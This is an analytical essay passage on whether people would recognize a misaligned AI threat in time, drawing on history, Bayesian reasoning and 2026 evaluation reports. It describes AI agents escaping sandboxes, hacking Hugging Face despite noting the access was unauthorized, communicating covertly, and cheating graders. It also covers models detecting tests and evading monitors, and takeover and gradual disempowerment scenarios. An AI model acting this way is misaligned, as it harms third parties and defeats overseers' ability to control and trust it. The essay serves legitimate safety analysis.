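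This question is hard to settle partly because a government that is blind to a threat and one that is buying time make the same concessions and may sound the same in public. A government that is buying time can hardly announce that it expects a war, since its opponent would hear it too. But its own voters are then also told that all is well, and may be unwilling to make sacrifices when the government finally asks for them. Private papers and budgets are better evidence than speeches or concessions, because they show whether the government was preparing as fast as it could.

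On both readings, Britain's leaders were less blind to the danger from Germany than the popular story suggests. If Schweller is right, they saw it but ranked it below stability at home, so their main failure was in their priorities. If Ripsman and Levy are right, they saw it and decided that they were not yet ready to fight, which may not have been a failure at all, depending on whether Britain could have armed sooner.

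If British leaders recognized the threat by 1936 and needed until about 1940 to catch up, they took about four years to do so. War began in September 1939. Germany attacked France in May 1940, and France surrendered about six weeks later. Britain had just enough time because the sea protected it.

Delay also makes sense only for the side that is gaining on the other. Suppose a state's strength is 60 and grows by 10 a year, while its opponent's is 80 and grows by 5. The state draws level after four years, so it should wait if it can. If the opponent grows by 15 a year instead, the gap widens from 20 to 40 over the same four years, and any concessions the state made to gain time have helped its opponent.

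### The coalition that beat Napoleon

Threatened states do sometimes see the danger in time, although it can take them several attempts. By 1812 France had broken up five coalitions in twenty years. Napoleon succeeded in large part because his enemies often fought him separately. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 while he defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz, and he crushed Prussia the next year. Russia made peace in 1807 and became his ally. Austria fought him again in 1809, with no other great power on the continent as an ally, and lost. When Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812, both Prussia and Austria supplied him with troops.

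By then, Europe's rulers had been aware of Napoleon for years, but had repeatedly decided that it was safer or more profitable to stay out of the fight against him or to join him.

Their calculations changed after Napoleon invaded Russia and lost most of an army of roughly half a million men. Prussia changed sides early in 1813. Austria tried to mediate, then joined the coalition in August after Napoleon refused its terms. Britain paid its allies subsidies, which partly offset each one's preference for letting the others bear the cost. The allies agreed to avoid battle with Napoleon himself where they could and to attack his subordinates instead. In October they had enough men in one place to beat him at Leipzig. The following March they promised one another in writing not to make a separate peace. Kennedy writes that "all the other nations" totally defeated him in 1813–15.

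So the final coalition succeeded because its enemy had made an enormous blunder, a rich member was willing to pay, and its members had long seen what happened to states that fought alone. Prussia had also used the years after its defeat to reform its army, partly along French lines. Most importantly, Prussia and Austria could learn from losing and try again, because Napoleon took territory and money from them but left their rulers and armies in place.

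### From rival states to AI

This record supports only a rough base rate. Outside modern Europe, rising powers often came to dominate their neighbors. Within it, the neighbors usually stopped them, sometimes after decades of mistakes. From this history alone, we would not assume that humanity was bound to respond to a mortal threat in time, or bound to fail. We would probably expect failures to come at least as often from poor priorities and a lack of cooperation as from not seeing the danger.

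However, this base rate comes from states facing other states, and those threats were comparatively easy to see. Hostile states had armies that spies could count, borders that troops visibly crossed, and leaders who made demands. When German soldiers entered the Rhineland, everyone knew what had happened and when. A misaligned AI might have none of these. It could run on the same servers as useful AI, in the country it threatened, and nobody would know whom to ask about its intentions.

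Schweller's work suggests that the kind of AI most likely to follow a protracted strategy would also be among the hardest to respond to. States react more strongly to sudden shifts of power than to gradual ones, and Schweller considers a rising power most dangerous when it wants to overturn the existing order but avoids risks. His example is Maoist China, which he contrasts with Khrushchev's Soviet Union, a power that took risks for limited aims and was easier to manage. The findings on sea powers suggest a similar difficulty, because states seldom unite against a power that seems to want their trade rather than their land. People mostly encounter AI as a product that companies sell them.

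The habit of responding to threats by arming and copying rivals could even do harm in the case of AI. A government that thinks the danger is another country's AI, as many in Washington and Beijing do, will want better AI of its own. That is sensible against a rival state, but it adds to the danger if the systems themselves are misaligned.

In one respect, people should find it easier to unite against AI. States could often survive submission, as Prussia did, and a minor ally of Napoleon might even prosper. If people believed that a victorious AI would leave them with nothing, they would have much less reason to stay out of the fight or change sides. But they might not believe it, since an AI that wanted allies would presumably promise them otherwise.

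Humanity would also lack the outside help that rescued several of the states in this record. France was defeated in 1940, but other great powers were still free to fight, and Allied armies liberated it four years later. If humanity as a whole lost control to AI, there would be no outside power to help regain it.

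## Would there be a visible contest to recognize?

People might never have evidence about a misaligned AI as plain as German troops in the Rhineland. That depends on how the AI gains power. It might seize power suddenly or spend years secretly building up its position. Humans could also lose control without any attack, through gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over work and decisions to AI in many small steps, each for an ordinary reason.

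| Course | What people could observe beforehand | What would make the stakes obvious |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden seizure of power | More capable AI and scattered misbehavior | The attack |
| Covert build-up | Useful AI with growing wealth, access and responsibility | A failed attempt to shut it down, or an attack once it no longer needed people |
| Gradual disempowerment | Economic growth, with people earning and deciding a shrinking share of the total | Possibly no single event |

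A sudden takeover attempt would be the easiest to recognize. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks one could come as early as 2027. Christiano (2026) explains in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that companies may soon automate AI research, which could lead to billions of AI agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything. Many of them might then try to overthrow a government. If people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%.

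If AI overthrew a government, the danger would be unmistakable, but people who first recognized it then would have very little time left. Recognizing it in time therefore depends largely on earlier signs. Christiano thinks many are already visible, including models that cheat and lie to get high scores.

### A conflict that would not look like one

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2023 that a conflict with AI would never look to people like humanity against AI. Real dangers are rarely as clear as the enemy people tend to imagine, one that everyone recognizes and knows everyone else recognizes. Smoke may mean a fire or bad cooking, and an odd feeling in the chest may mean a heart attack or nothing. People who are unsure hesitate to call for help, partly because they would look foolish if they were wrong.

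A capable AI could exploit that hesitation. Shutting it down would do clear and immediate harm, while the harm from leaving it on would be uncertain, so governments would choose measured responses that were too slow. Ruthenis thinks that 90% confidence is very different from 99% when many people have to act together, and that the AI would have to blunder badly for a whole society to reach 99%.

On this account, the point of no return comes long before anyone gets hurt, and some people might not know by then that a takeover is under way.

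One reader replied that a powerful AI would have little reason to put ten years of effort into a secret attack if an open one would work. That is a fair objection to the claim that a conflict would never be visible, but it isn't very comforting. An AI that had no need to hide would presumably attack suddenly, and people would see the contest only once they were losing it.

A better reason for doubt is that Ruthenis assumes an AI could hide its misalignment from millions of users, some of them suspicious, without a serious slip. The essay offers no evidence that any system could do this, though it does explain why people might fail to act on smaller slips.

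### Why a helpful AI and a hostile one would look alike

An AI's first steps toward a good goal and a bad one are often the same, because money, computing power, trust and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any goal. Suppose an AI that orders supplies for a hospital asks for access to the hospital's accounts. A helpful system might ask because it could order more sensibly if it knew the budget. A hostile system that wanted the access for later use would give the same explanation.

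An AI that cared about people would not always act like a hostile one. It would pass up power it could get only by deceiving people or starting a conflict. But a hostile AI that wanted people's trust might also pass up such power for a while.

Developers also train away the differences they can see. When they penalize a model for misbehaving in training, they see less misbehavior afterwards, either because the model has improved or because the remaining misbehavior is harder to spot. Christiano warns that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

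Bayes' rule shows how this affects what people ought to believe. They should start with the odds they would give before seeing the evidence, then multiply by how much likelier the evidence is from a hostile system than from a safe one:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the system is hostile ÷ probability if it is safe)

Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a system is hostile, or odds of 1 to 9 (the figures here are invented). Evidence that is equally likely whether or not the system is hostile leaves their estimate at 10%. Even a thousand helpful answers wouldn't change it if a hostile system would have given them too. If people see something twice as likely to come from a hostile system as from one that isn't, the odds double to 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18%.

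An 18% chance that a widely used AI is hostile ought to frighten people, but the odds are still more than four to one that it is safe. A minister who ordered hospitals to stop using it would probably disrupt them for nothing. At this rate, people would need seven independent pieces of evidence to pass 90%, and ten to pass 99%. Independent evidence is hard to get, since seven reports of the same glitch add little more than one would. Somebody who started at 1% instead of 10% would reach only about 56% after the same seven pieces of evidence, so two reasonable people could still disagree about whether to act.

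### What quiet years would show

In Yampolskiy's argument from strategic patience, people's vigilance also fades during the decades that a hostile AI could spend waiting.

Years without an attack would give people a seemingly good reason to relax. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that an AI is hostile, and that a hostile AI has a 10% chance of attacking in any given year. A hostile AI would then go ten years without attacking about 35% of the time. After ten quiet years, people should lower their estimate of the chance that the AI is hostile from 10% to about 4%.

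That reasoning is correct for an impatient enemy. If a hostile AI would certainly wait out the ten years, quiet years are as likely with it as with a safe one, and people should keep their estimate at 10%. Suppose people don't know which kind they might face and split their 10% evenly between the two. After ten quiet years, their estimate should fall to about 7%, with nearly three quarters of the remaining danger coming from the patient kind. People could then reasonably relax a little, but they would be wrong to dismiss the inspectors, because a patient AI would be waiting for them to go.

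Vigilance might fade faster than the evidence justified. A safety agency that has found nothing for ten years is an easy target for budget cuts, and its younger staff may never have seen a reason for the rules they enforce.

However, the longer an AI waits, the more often developers are likely to retrain or replace it, and companies currently replace their leading models within months. This is a substantial protection for now, but people could lose it without noticing if they came to depend so heavily on one system that they no longer dared to change it.

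### What tests and monitors can detect

To tell a hostile system from a safe one, people need evidence that one would produce more often than the other. The obvious way to get it is to put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and see what it does. That works much less well if the model can tell it is being tested.

Leading models now often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In its own audits, Anthropic looked for such awareness in the model's internal activity and reported that it influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) complains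 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no indication of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

People can learn almost nothing from a safety test if a hostile system usually recognizes it as a test. Suppose, in another invented example, that a safe system always passes, while a hostile system passes half the time when it believes the situation is real. If the hostile system never recognizes the test, a pass should lower people's estimate of the chance that the system is hostile from 10% to about 5%. If it recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, it passes 95% of the time, and a pass should lower the estimate only to about 9.5%.

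AI models that suspect a test can behave worse than they do in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations from the anonymized records of Codex, the company's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. Models succeeded in the test 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect the warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick.

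The two researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly, and that six models is a small sample. The tests still had some value, because models that scored better in them also tended to do better in real use, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out. So test awareness makes both good and bad results harder to interpret, which pushes the ratio in Bayes' rule toward 1, but it does not show that a model is hiding something.

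Developers can also monitor models at work, typically by having a second AI review what a model does, what it writes while reasoning, or both. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how such oversight could degrade. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties this oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

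One of those properties is that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed at most about 6 minutes. 凤凰网 also describes an experiment in which researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment for testing, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These results show what models can do when instructed, not what they are inclined to do. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, even though the researchers had switched off its safeguards.

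AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. In the sandbox experiment, the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats the decline as a problem for oversight in general, and the institute sees no sign that it will reverse by itself. Even good records help only if somebody looks in the right place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not find a January 2026 incident until August.

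If a model's behavior and writing reveal less, researchers can try to read its internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe this activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have captured some of the information in the activity. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, researchers used this method to find cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

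The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the researchers had to check their findings by other means. A tool like this may also show that a model suspects it is being tested without showing what the model would do if it had no such suspicion.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, used to aim mainly at a complete understanding of how they work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift toward work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that models may do more of their thinking without showing it in their written reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate monitors that inspect internal activity. The tools for reading an AI's intentions from its internal activity may therefore not be ready when people need them.

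### When nobody attacks

None of these tools would give a warning if there were no hostile system to find. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers. They think we underestimate how much this need matters because we have never seen it disappear. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and the customer earns money by doing other useful work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

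If AI could do almost any job better and more cheaply, this arrangement would start to break down. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to those that did not. Investors would prefer AI workers, which companies can copy, to people, who take years to train. Young people would have less reason to learn skills that AI was about to acquire, and employers would have less reason to teach them, so fewer people would be able to take the work back from AI. Wages would fall as a share of income, and people would have less influence over what the economy produced.

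One engineer gave a small example of this from inside a company that relied heavily on data. The company replaced human decision-makers with machine-learning models wherever it could and gradually cut its workforce over several years. Every step clearly raised profits, and nobody there needed to intend anything about the future of humanity.

The state and culture might not correct the problem, because the same change would affect them too. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work, so it would have less reason to give them a say. AI would also give governments more influence over what people think, which could make it harder for citizens to organize. Companies that grew rich from AI could spend money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, then use the resulting policies to grow richer.

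People might feel better off for a long time, even as they lost power to AI. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In the relative case, rapid growth could hide the shift in power. By the time AI was outbidding people for land and energy, they might lack the influence to do anything about it.

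A struggle with misaligned AI may not count as a contest at all. The stakes would be existential, but people would have no opponent to unite against and no attack to repel. They would lack the reasons people had to keep fighting Napoleon, or to keep fighting while their cities were bombed.

However, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes, accounts of this kind assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could easily interrupt that progress. People who had lost their incomes would have a reason to object and, at least early on, the votes to do so.

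### What people would notice

There might be visible signs of a contest because people will build weaker AI systems before stronger ones, and some of the weaker ones might have bad goals and poor judgment. They might act against people too soon, or underestimate how quickly people could shut down a data center. People could then learn about the danger from an AI that was not yet able to win. But developers would correct the fault they had found, which could leave them with systems that failed less visibly.

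Large transfers of wealth and power are also difficult to miss. Two readers of Ruthenis's essay debated whether people would tolerate them. One expected AIs to gain influence without a conspiracy, for banal reasons and mostly in the open, and thought people would accept this because AI was benefiting them so much. The other asked why, if AIs were obviously acquiring money and power, people would not train competing AIs that did not take a cut.

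The first reader thought that people would try, but that they would eventually lose patience and settle for imperfect systems, each of which would reduce human control a little. The second thought that people could probably build AI that stayed under their control, and expected any loss to be closer to a one-time reduction than a steady decline. A single 5% loss would leave people with 95% of their control, while losing 2% of what remains every year would leave them with about 36% after fifty years, even though no single year's loss would seem worth a fight.

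The second reader also predicted that people would "justifiably freak out" if powerful AIs clearly had long-run preferences of their own. The first reader agreed, and expected governments to slow the deployment of powerful systems they could not control, but doubted that people would hold back for centuries. The second replied that even four years of careful use of extremely powerful AI could achieve a great deal, perhaps including better ways to control later systems.

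Another reader suggested that people could defend themselves against AIs that might betray them by using AIs that couldn't. A skeptic replied that the most powerful systems would probably all be copies or variants of one model, so if one was hostile, the others would be too. Variety among AI systems therefore matters for detection as well as defense, because an independently built AI might report what a hostile one was doing, while a copy might share its reasons to stay quiet.

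These are good reasons to doubt that humanity could lose everything without noticing. They are strongest when an AI's aims are clear, but a covert build-up would keep those aims unclear. In gradual disempowerment, people could measure much of what they were losing. If American workers' share of income fell from 60% to 40%, economists would report it and politicians would argue about it for years. But most of them would probably see it as a problem of unemployment and inequality, and respond with payments to people who had lost their jobs. The payments would give people the comfort they had asked for, while AI went on making the decisions.

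## Would incidents and warning shots reveal the stakes?

A frightening incident might persuade people that humanity is fighting for survival, which statistics about workers' share of income are unlikely to do. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that could show people the danger of more capable AI. Many people who expect humanity to respond in time are counting on one. They reason that weaker AI systems will do alarming things before stronger ones can do fatal things, and that governments will then act.

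We can now compare this expectation with real events. In 2026, AI agents from two leading companies attacked computer systems that nobody had meant them to attack.

### What a warning shot has to do

An alarming event changes policy only if a good many things go right. People who work on AI governance have set out eight conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a real chance of happening |
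| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent the catastrophe |
| Visceral | It makes an impression on people who do not follow AI |
| Sudden | It happens too quickly for people to get used to it |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to make them reconsider what they believe |
| Attributed to AI | People think AI caused it, whether or not they are right |
| Causes backlash | It makes people want to restrain AI development instead of speeding it up |
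| Response available | Somebody has a workable policy ready and is in a position to promote it |

If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each condition, and the conditions were independent, it would meet all eight only about 17% of the time. Five such events would still give people about a 60% chance that at least one of them worked. (The 80% is invented, and real events are not independent. A warning that people ignore may make the next one less surprising, or it may make them readier to believe it.)

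Somebody could plausibly start a pandemic with the help of AI, because the best AI systems can already enable a wider range of people to work on dangerous germs, and companies' safeguards are imperfect. Such a pandemic would be sudden, shocking and unexpected. But it might not be a timely warning, since a severe one could keep governments busy for years while AI development continued at nearly the same pace.

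Attributing an outbreak to AI would be even harder. Scientists still disagree about the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza. Investigators would have to trace the germ to its maker and then show that AI had made a real difference. The germ might show no sign of design. An AI company might not have kept records of the relevant conversations, or might prefer not to publish them.

Even if everyone agreed that AI was to blame, they might not turn against it. Doctors would be using AI to look for treatments, and AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself against the next attack. The obvious policy would be to prepare for pandemics by stockpiling masks and improving monitoring, which would save lives but do nothing about misaligned AI.

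### COVID-19 and Sputnik

*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) uses the response to COVID-19 to predict how governments would respond to an AI warning shot. The pandemic killed millions of people and may have started in a laboratory, yet governments came nowhere near a worldwide ban on the riskiest gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. A ban should have been easy, because some experts were already worried before the pandemic, governments often fund the research themselves, few scientists do it, and no large industry depends on it. AI has far more money behind it, and its dangers are harder to demonstrate, so Soares expects governments to do worse with AI.

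COVID-19 was a poor warning about laboratories, however, because nobody could show that it came from one. Many governments responded to the pandemic itself within weeks, closing schools, offices and borders at enormous cost, and people were receiving the first vaccines before the end of 2020. But governments gave much less priority to preventing the next pandemic. In the United States, a proposal to spend $30 billion on pandemic preparedness was dropped from a larger bill, though one of Soares's readers pointed to smaller sums that seemed to have survived.

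In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, note that by August 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research. That was more than five years after the pandemic began, and there was still little or no international coordination. Governments that treated AI the same way would respond vigorously once the emergency was obvious, which might be after the point of no return.

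Governments have responded much more strongly to other threats. One reader replied to Soares with a list that included the September 11 attacks, the Y2K computer bug, the tracking of dangerous asteroids, and the Nunn–Lugar program, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. Governments started work on the Y2K bug and on asteroids without waiting for a catastrophe. Soares's defenders answered that AI is a much harder problem than any of these. The Y2K bug, for example, had a known cause, a known solution and a fixed date.

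Sputnik is a good example of a harmless event that changed policy quickly. When the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite in October 1957, Americans could pick up its radio signal as it passed overhead. They understood that a rocket able to launch it might carry a bomb to their cities. Within a year, the United States had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and had passed a law to fund more science education.

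Sputnik met most of the eight conditions, but it led Americans to build more rockets rather than oppose them, because they thought the danger was their rival's lead. An alarming AI incident could similarly lead a country to build more AI, particularly if the AI involved came from another country. A government can also respond to a disaster by acting against the wrong target. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do. They think politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, but only if enough of them already wanted a ban.

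### Why people shrug off near misses

People have to infer that an event is a warning shot. The writer Gwern makes this point in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, using the example of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In 2023 Sydney threatened to harm some of its users or report them to the police. Many people found the threats funny because Sydney could do neither. Microsoft patched the chatbot, and users joked about Sydney's outbursts and set them to music.

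Gwern thinks early warnings will usually come from AIs that try to do harm and fail. Such an AI will seem incompetent, and people will be tempted to conclude that there was never any danger. Safety engineers call a version of this mistake the normalization of deviance. For example, workers at a steel plant notice a fault, nothing bad happens, and they learn to live with it. After the plant blows up, investigators find a long list of earlier faults that look like obvious warnings in hindsight.

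People do sometimes take near misses seriously. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the accident turned many Americans against nuclear power and led to stricter regulation. A popular film about a reactor accident had opened less than two weeks earlier, so people had a story ready to explain what they were seeing. (The accident does not explain the whole decline of the American nuclear industry, which had already been canceling reactors because of their cost.)

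Yudkowsky and Soares are more worried about slow change. Around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in experiments, and people have generally not been alarmed. Each time, there were reasons not to worry: it happened only occasionally, researchers had contrived the situation, or the model was perhaps playing a role. These were often fair points. But when a later model tries a little harder to escape, people no longer treat it as news.

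They also doubt that the harm will grow in proportion to the danger, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet. Any disaster that people survive will probably involve a fairly limited AI, so its developer can blame the disaster on those limits. For instance, if criminals tricked an AI into helping them, the company could say that a smarter one would have recognized the trick.

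Even people who take a warning seriously may not be able to learn much from it. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA understood its spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and redesign it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers cannot trace bad behavior to anything like a faulty wire, and that they instead retrain the model until the behavior becomes rare.

### Preparing people to understand an incident

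Holly Elmore, in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, agrees that people do not automatically understand what a disaster means, but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more capable AI. She imagines an AI that controls the machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimize costs and suffering. The news would come out one hospital at a time, and one hospital might blame a power cut while another blamed a faulty update. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

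Elmore thinks an event works as a warning if people already know it would confirm the danger, recognize it quickly when it happens, and can see what to do next. ChatGPT was such a warning for her. She had thought for years about what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation, and after seeing ChatGPT do it, she left her job in another field and became a campaigner.

This describes well how one person changed her mind, but most people who tried ChatGPT had not spent years preparing for it, and hundreds of millions simply found it useful. Preparation also conflicts a little with the need for surprise, because people who have heard many predictions of AI misbehavior may understand an incident better but find it less shocking.

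Advocates could draft policies before an incident and ask officials to agree in advance on what would count as a warning. One reader of *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests showing officials a planned demonstration and getting them to agree that something would have to be done if it succeeded. This would partly address Gwern's objection, because people would have chosen their conclusion before they had a reason to avoid it.

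People who agree in advance on what would count as a warning shot could still disagree about whether a particular event qualifies. According to Elmore, AI safety researchers used to agree that they would want to shut everything down if they caught a model deceiving its developers about its goals. When an experiment at Anthropic seemed to show this, experts disagreed about whether it was what they had meant, and no shutdown followed.

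### What would change forecasters' minds

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute give some idea of how much an incident might change informed people's minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics in the spring of 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

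Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding.

The participants also said what they would think if certain things happened by 2030. These are median answers.

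| If this happened by 2030 | Skeptics' estimate of the risk | Concerned group's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% |
| AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 1.3% | 17% |
| Developers tried to disable or destroy an expensive AI because it had sought power | 0.2% | 30% |
| Countries enforced a halt to AI research for at least six months | 0.09% | 9% |

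Two deadly events would raise the median skeptic's estimate about tenfold, but only to near 1%. In a quick forecast, the concerned group said such events would raise their estimate to 37%. When they spent at least an hour on a similar question, they said it would fall to 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%.

These answers are hard to interpret because an incident can raise the estimate by showing that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but can also lower it by provoking a response that makes them safer. Someone who expected a strong response might understand the danger and still give a lower figure. So the study does not directly measure how frightened people would be.

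Skeptics also cannot expect to change their minds much without contradicting their current estimates. If a forecaster thought there was a 10% chance that new evidence would raise her estimate to 1%, that possibility alone would add 0.1% (0.1 × 1%) to her estimate today. A forecaster whose estimate is 0.1% therefore cannot expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. This is one reason the best question, about AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 on average. Some evidence might still persuade the skeptics, but they did not expect to see it.

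Each group would learn the most from answers about its own peers. Skeptics wanted to know whether superforecasters would come to think the risk was much higher, and the concerned group wanted to know whether leading alignment researchers would come to think it was much lower. This suggests that whether an incident persuades people may depend largely on how those they trust interpret it.

People with very different estimates of the risk from AI may still agree about priorities. One skeptic told Rosenberg and colleagues that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But researchers paid the 22 participants to spend weeks thinking about AI, so they are not much like a parliament, and neither the skeptics nor the more worried participants had to give anything up.

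In the second study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would change the participants' views on AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much they would learn from the answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those of these questions due to be settled by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. This supports the case for preparation because it suggests that careful interviews can identify in advance which events should count as warnings, at least for forecasters.

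### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could find and exploit software flaws without some of the safeguards it uses in public products. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got online and looked for answers to the test.

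OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account from August, describes how this happened. Some of the problems in the test may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another. The agents were meant to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages, pooled what they learned and divided up the work. They eventually entered dozens of Hugging Face's servers and parts of OpenAI's own network. Some noted in their written reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorized, but carried on. Most of them gained nothing from the attack, because they already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted.

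The incident happened while OpenAI could still shut the agents down. Attribution was unusually clear because OpenAI had records of what its agents did and wrote. The disclosure came on a single day and surprised many people, although AI safety researchers had predicted this kind of behavior for years. But the incident was not very visceral, because nobody was hurt, OpenAI's customers lost no data, and most people would struggle to picture a stolen server password.

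Everyone agreed that AI had done it, but they drew different lessons. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. *An AI Security Facepalm*, by the consultancy Forrester, also described it as unprecedented, but the title makes it sound like an embarrassing mistake. In *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, Bailey (2026) took it as a sign of how powerful AI was becoming and said it raised important questions of governance. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the incident, showed little sign of a backlash against AI. He concluded that every defender should have broad access to it.

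These interpretations can all be partly right. The agents had goals that OpenAI did not intend, and OpenAI failed to contain them. People who focus on the unintended goals will worry about what a more capable system would do, while those who focus on the failed containment will want better containment.

Some of the evidence was available earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, and the company acknowledged, that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize that the agents had set up a message board or understand why their communication mattered. OpenAI's repairs to the system incidentally erased the messages, and after the company restarted the tests, the agents found another way to communicate. OpenAI had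 plenty of experts and full access to the records, but it still took nearly two months to connect the evidence.

OpenAI's investigation identified four patterns behind the agents' behavior: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. It also found that the cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common during training. This is closer to NASA's investigation of Apollo 1 than Yudkowsky and Soares would lead us to expect, but OpenAI only explained what encouraged the behavior and found no equivalent of the faulty wire. The investigators also relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may reveal less in future models.

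The incident did affect priorities inside OpenAI. The company locked away the research model most responsible, tightened its controls even though this slowed research, and delayed some training. But it still meant to build stronger systems, and the August account mentions safeguards for its next, more capable model.

The forecasters' answers from 2023 suggest why outsiders might not have been more alarmed. The median skeptic gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system because it had sought power. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI deactivated a model whose agents had collected passwords and taken control of servers. Whether this counts is debatable, because the agents sought access only to pass a test. But even if it does, the median skeptic had expected such an event to raise the risk to just 0.2%.

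### Claude on real websites

OpenAI's disclosure apparently worked as a warning for at least one other company. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own cybersecurity tests. That same day, it found signs that Claude may have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests. On July 30 it announced that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. Meta soon reported similar incidents.

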